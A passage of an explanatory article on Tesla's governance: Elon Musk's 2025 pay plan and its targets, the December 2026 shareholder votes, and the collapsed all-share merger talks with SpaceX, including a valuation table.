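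Supporters of the plan argue that Musk gets nothing if he fails, and that if he raises Tesla's value to $8.5 trillion, the other shareholders become much richer too. Reaching that level from $1.53 trillion in nine years would take growth of about 21% a year. Musk's extra shares would reduce everyone else's part of the company by about 11%, which is small compared with such a gain. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, also warned before the vote that Musk, who has several other companies that could use his time, might leave if he didn't get the award.

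Critics objected to the size of Elon Musk's pay plan and to Tesla's dependence on him. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted against the plan for these reasons, and ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise institutions on how to vote, recommended doing the same. The plan still passed with more than 75% of the votes.

The easiest targets are also a problem, because Musk could meet them and earn the first part of the award even if car sales shrank and the share price barely kept up with inflation. Tesla needs to deliver about 10 million more cars by late 2035 to reach 20 million, or roughly 1.1 million a year, a third fewer than it delivered in 2025. A market value of $2 trillion would require growth of only about 3% a year from October's level. At that valuation, the first part of the award would be worth about $18 billion.

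The later parts of the award are much harder to earn, because each requires meeting another operating target as well as reaching a higher market value. But several of the operating targets count products, such as a million robotaxis, whether or not they make money. At $8,200 each, a million robotaxis would justify only about a tenth of the gap in Tesla's valuation. The adjusted profit targets partly correct for this, because Musk would have to meet most of them to earn the whole award.

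Tying Musk's pay to Tesla's market value also gives him an incentive to make optimistic forecasts, since these can raise the share price just as building a better business can. Shareholders should worry about this because he has a long record of making such forecasts. The holding period helps, since he can't sell quickly after a temporary rise.

### Individuals, institutions and the December votes

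Musk holds nearly a fifth of Tesla. Individual investors own around a third by most estimates, which is unusually large for a company of this size, and funds and other institutions own most of the rest. Individual investors have been more loyal to Musk than institutions have. Before a 2024 vote on an older pay award, he said that about 90% of the small shareholders who had voted so far supported it. He had an interest in publicising that number, but it is consistent with the institutions' more divided response to the 2025 pay plan.

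The patience of individual investors may help explain why Tesla's valuation has held up despite so many missed forecasts. Institutions often have limits on risk or must answer to clients after a bad year, but someone who bought Tesla because they believe in Musk's long-term plans can wait indefinitely. This explanation is hard to test without knowing who bought and sold after each event.

On 3 December 2026, shareholders re-elected Musk, Denholm and JB Straubel, a Tesla co-founder, to the board for three years. They also approved the company's 2025 executive pay in an advisory vote. That vote did not approve a new trillion-dollar plan or release any shares to Musk, according to 金融界's *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案* (2026). The third agenda item was the auditor's appointment.

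The results show that shareholders weren't in revolt, but they are weak evidence of support for robotaxis. Shareholders did not vote on the spending plan, the discontinuation of car models or the proposed merger. A shareholder who disliked all three could still have preferred the existing directors to unknown replacements.

### The failed merger with SpaceX

Tesla and SpaceX each set up a special committee in October to discuss a merger. 财联社 reported that Musk, who runs both companies, told SpaceX's investors he thought the merger was a good idea but could not take part because of his conflict of interest. Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung negotiated for Tesla, and Roelof Botha and Randy Glein for SpaceX, according to The News International's *SpaceX and Tesla advance talks on record $3.5 trillion merger* (2026).

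By the end of November, Tesla and SpaceX were considering a deal in which Tesla's shareholders would receive only SpaceX shares. EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Weigh Potential All-Stock Merger* (2026) put SpaceX's market value at about $1.8 trillion and the combined company's at about $3.4 trillion, which leaves about $1.6 trillion for Tesla.

In an all-share deal, the value the committees place on each company determines how much of the merged company its shareholders get. The table keeps SpaceX at $1.8 trillion and assumes the merged company is worth $3.4 trillion, whatever values the committees agree on.

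| Value the deal places on Tesla | Tesla shareholders' part of the merged company | What that part is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $1.6 trillion | 47% | $1.60 trillion |
| $1.4 trillion | 44% | $1.49 trillion |
| $1.2 trillion | 40% | $1.36 trillion |

If Tesla and SpaceX disagreed by $200 billion over Tesla's value, choosing one figure over the other would shift more than $100 billion between their shareholders. SpaceX's directors had good reason to resist paying the full market price for Tesla, because its value depends so heavily on products it barely sells. Tesla's directors also had reason to be wary, since SpaceX's shares had dropped about 35% from their peak by October.

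The merger would also have turned $10,000 of Tesla shares into about $4,700 in Tesla's cars, taxis and robots and $5,300 in rockets, satellites and xAI. That would have reduced shareholders' losses if the robotaxis failed, but also roughly halved their gains if the robotaxis succeeded. Shareholders who wanted to own both companies could already buy SpaceX shares themselves.

Tesla's other shareholders can still outvote Musk, but he controls a majority of the votes at SpaceX, according to 李. If the two companies had merged and kept SpaceX's voting rules, Tesla's shareholders would also have lost their power to replace him. The best argument for the merger was that it would have ended disputes over who pays for shared projects such as the Terafab chip plant.

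On 3 December CNBC reported that Tesla and SpaceX hoped to announce a merger before Christmas, while Denholm told Tesla's shareholders that she could not promise one. The talks were over four days later, and Tesla said the committees could not agree on terms, including valuation, according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026). SpaceX said it would pursue its "stand-alone strategy". Stumpf reports in *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All* that analysts thought Tesla's high valuation may have contributed to the breakdown.

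Both companies dissolved their committees. The independent directors showed they could refuse a deal Musk favoured, which is encouraging for shareholders who worry about his conflicts of interest. But Tesla and SpaceX still plan to build Terafab together, and Tesla now needs another way to negotiate its share of the cost without Musk.
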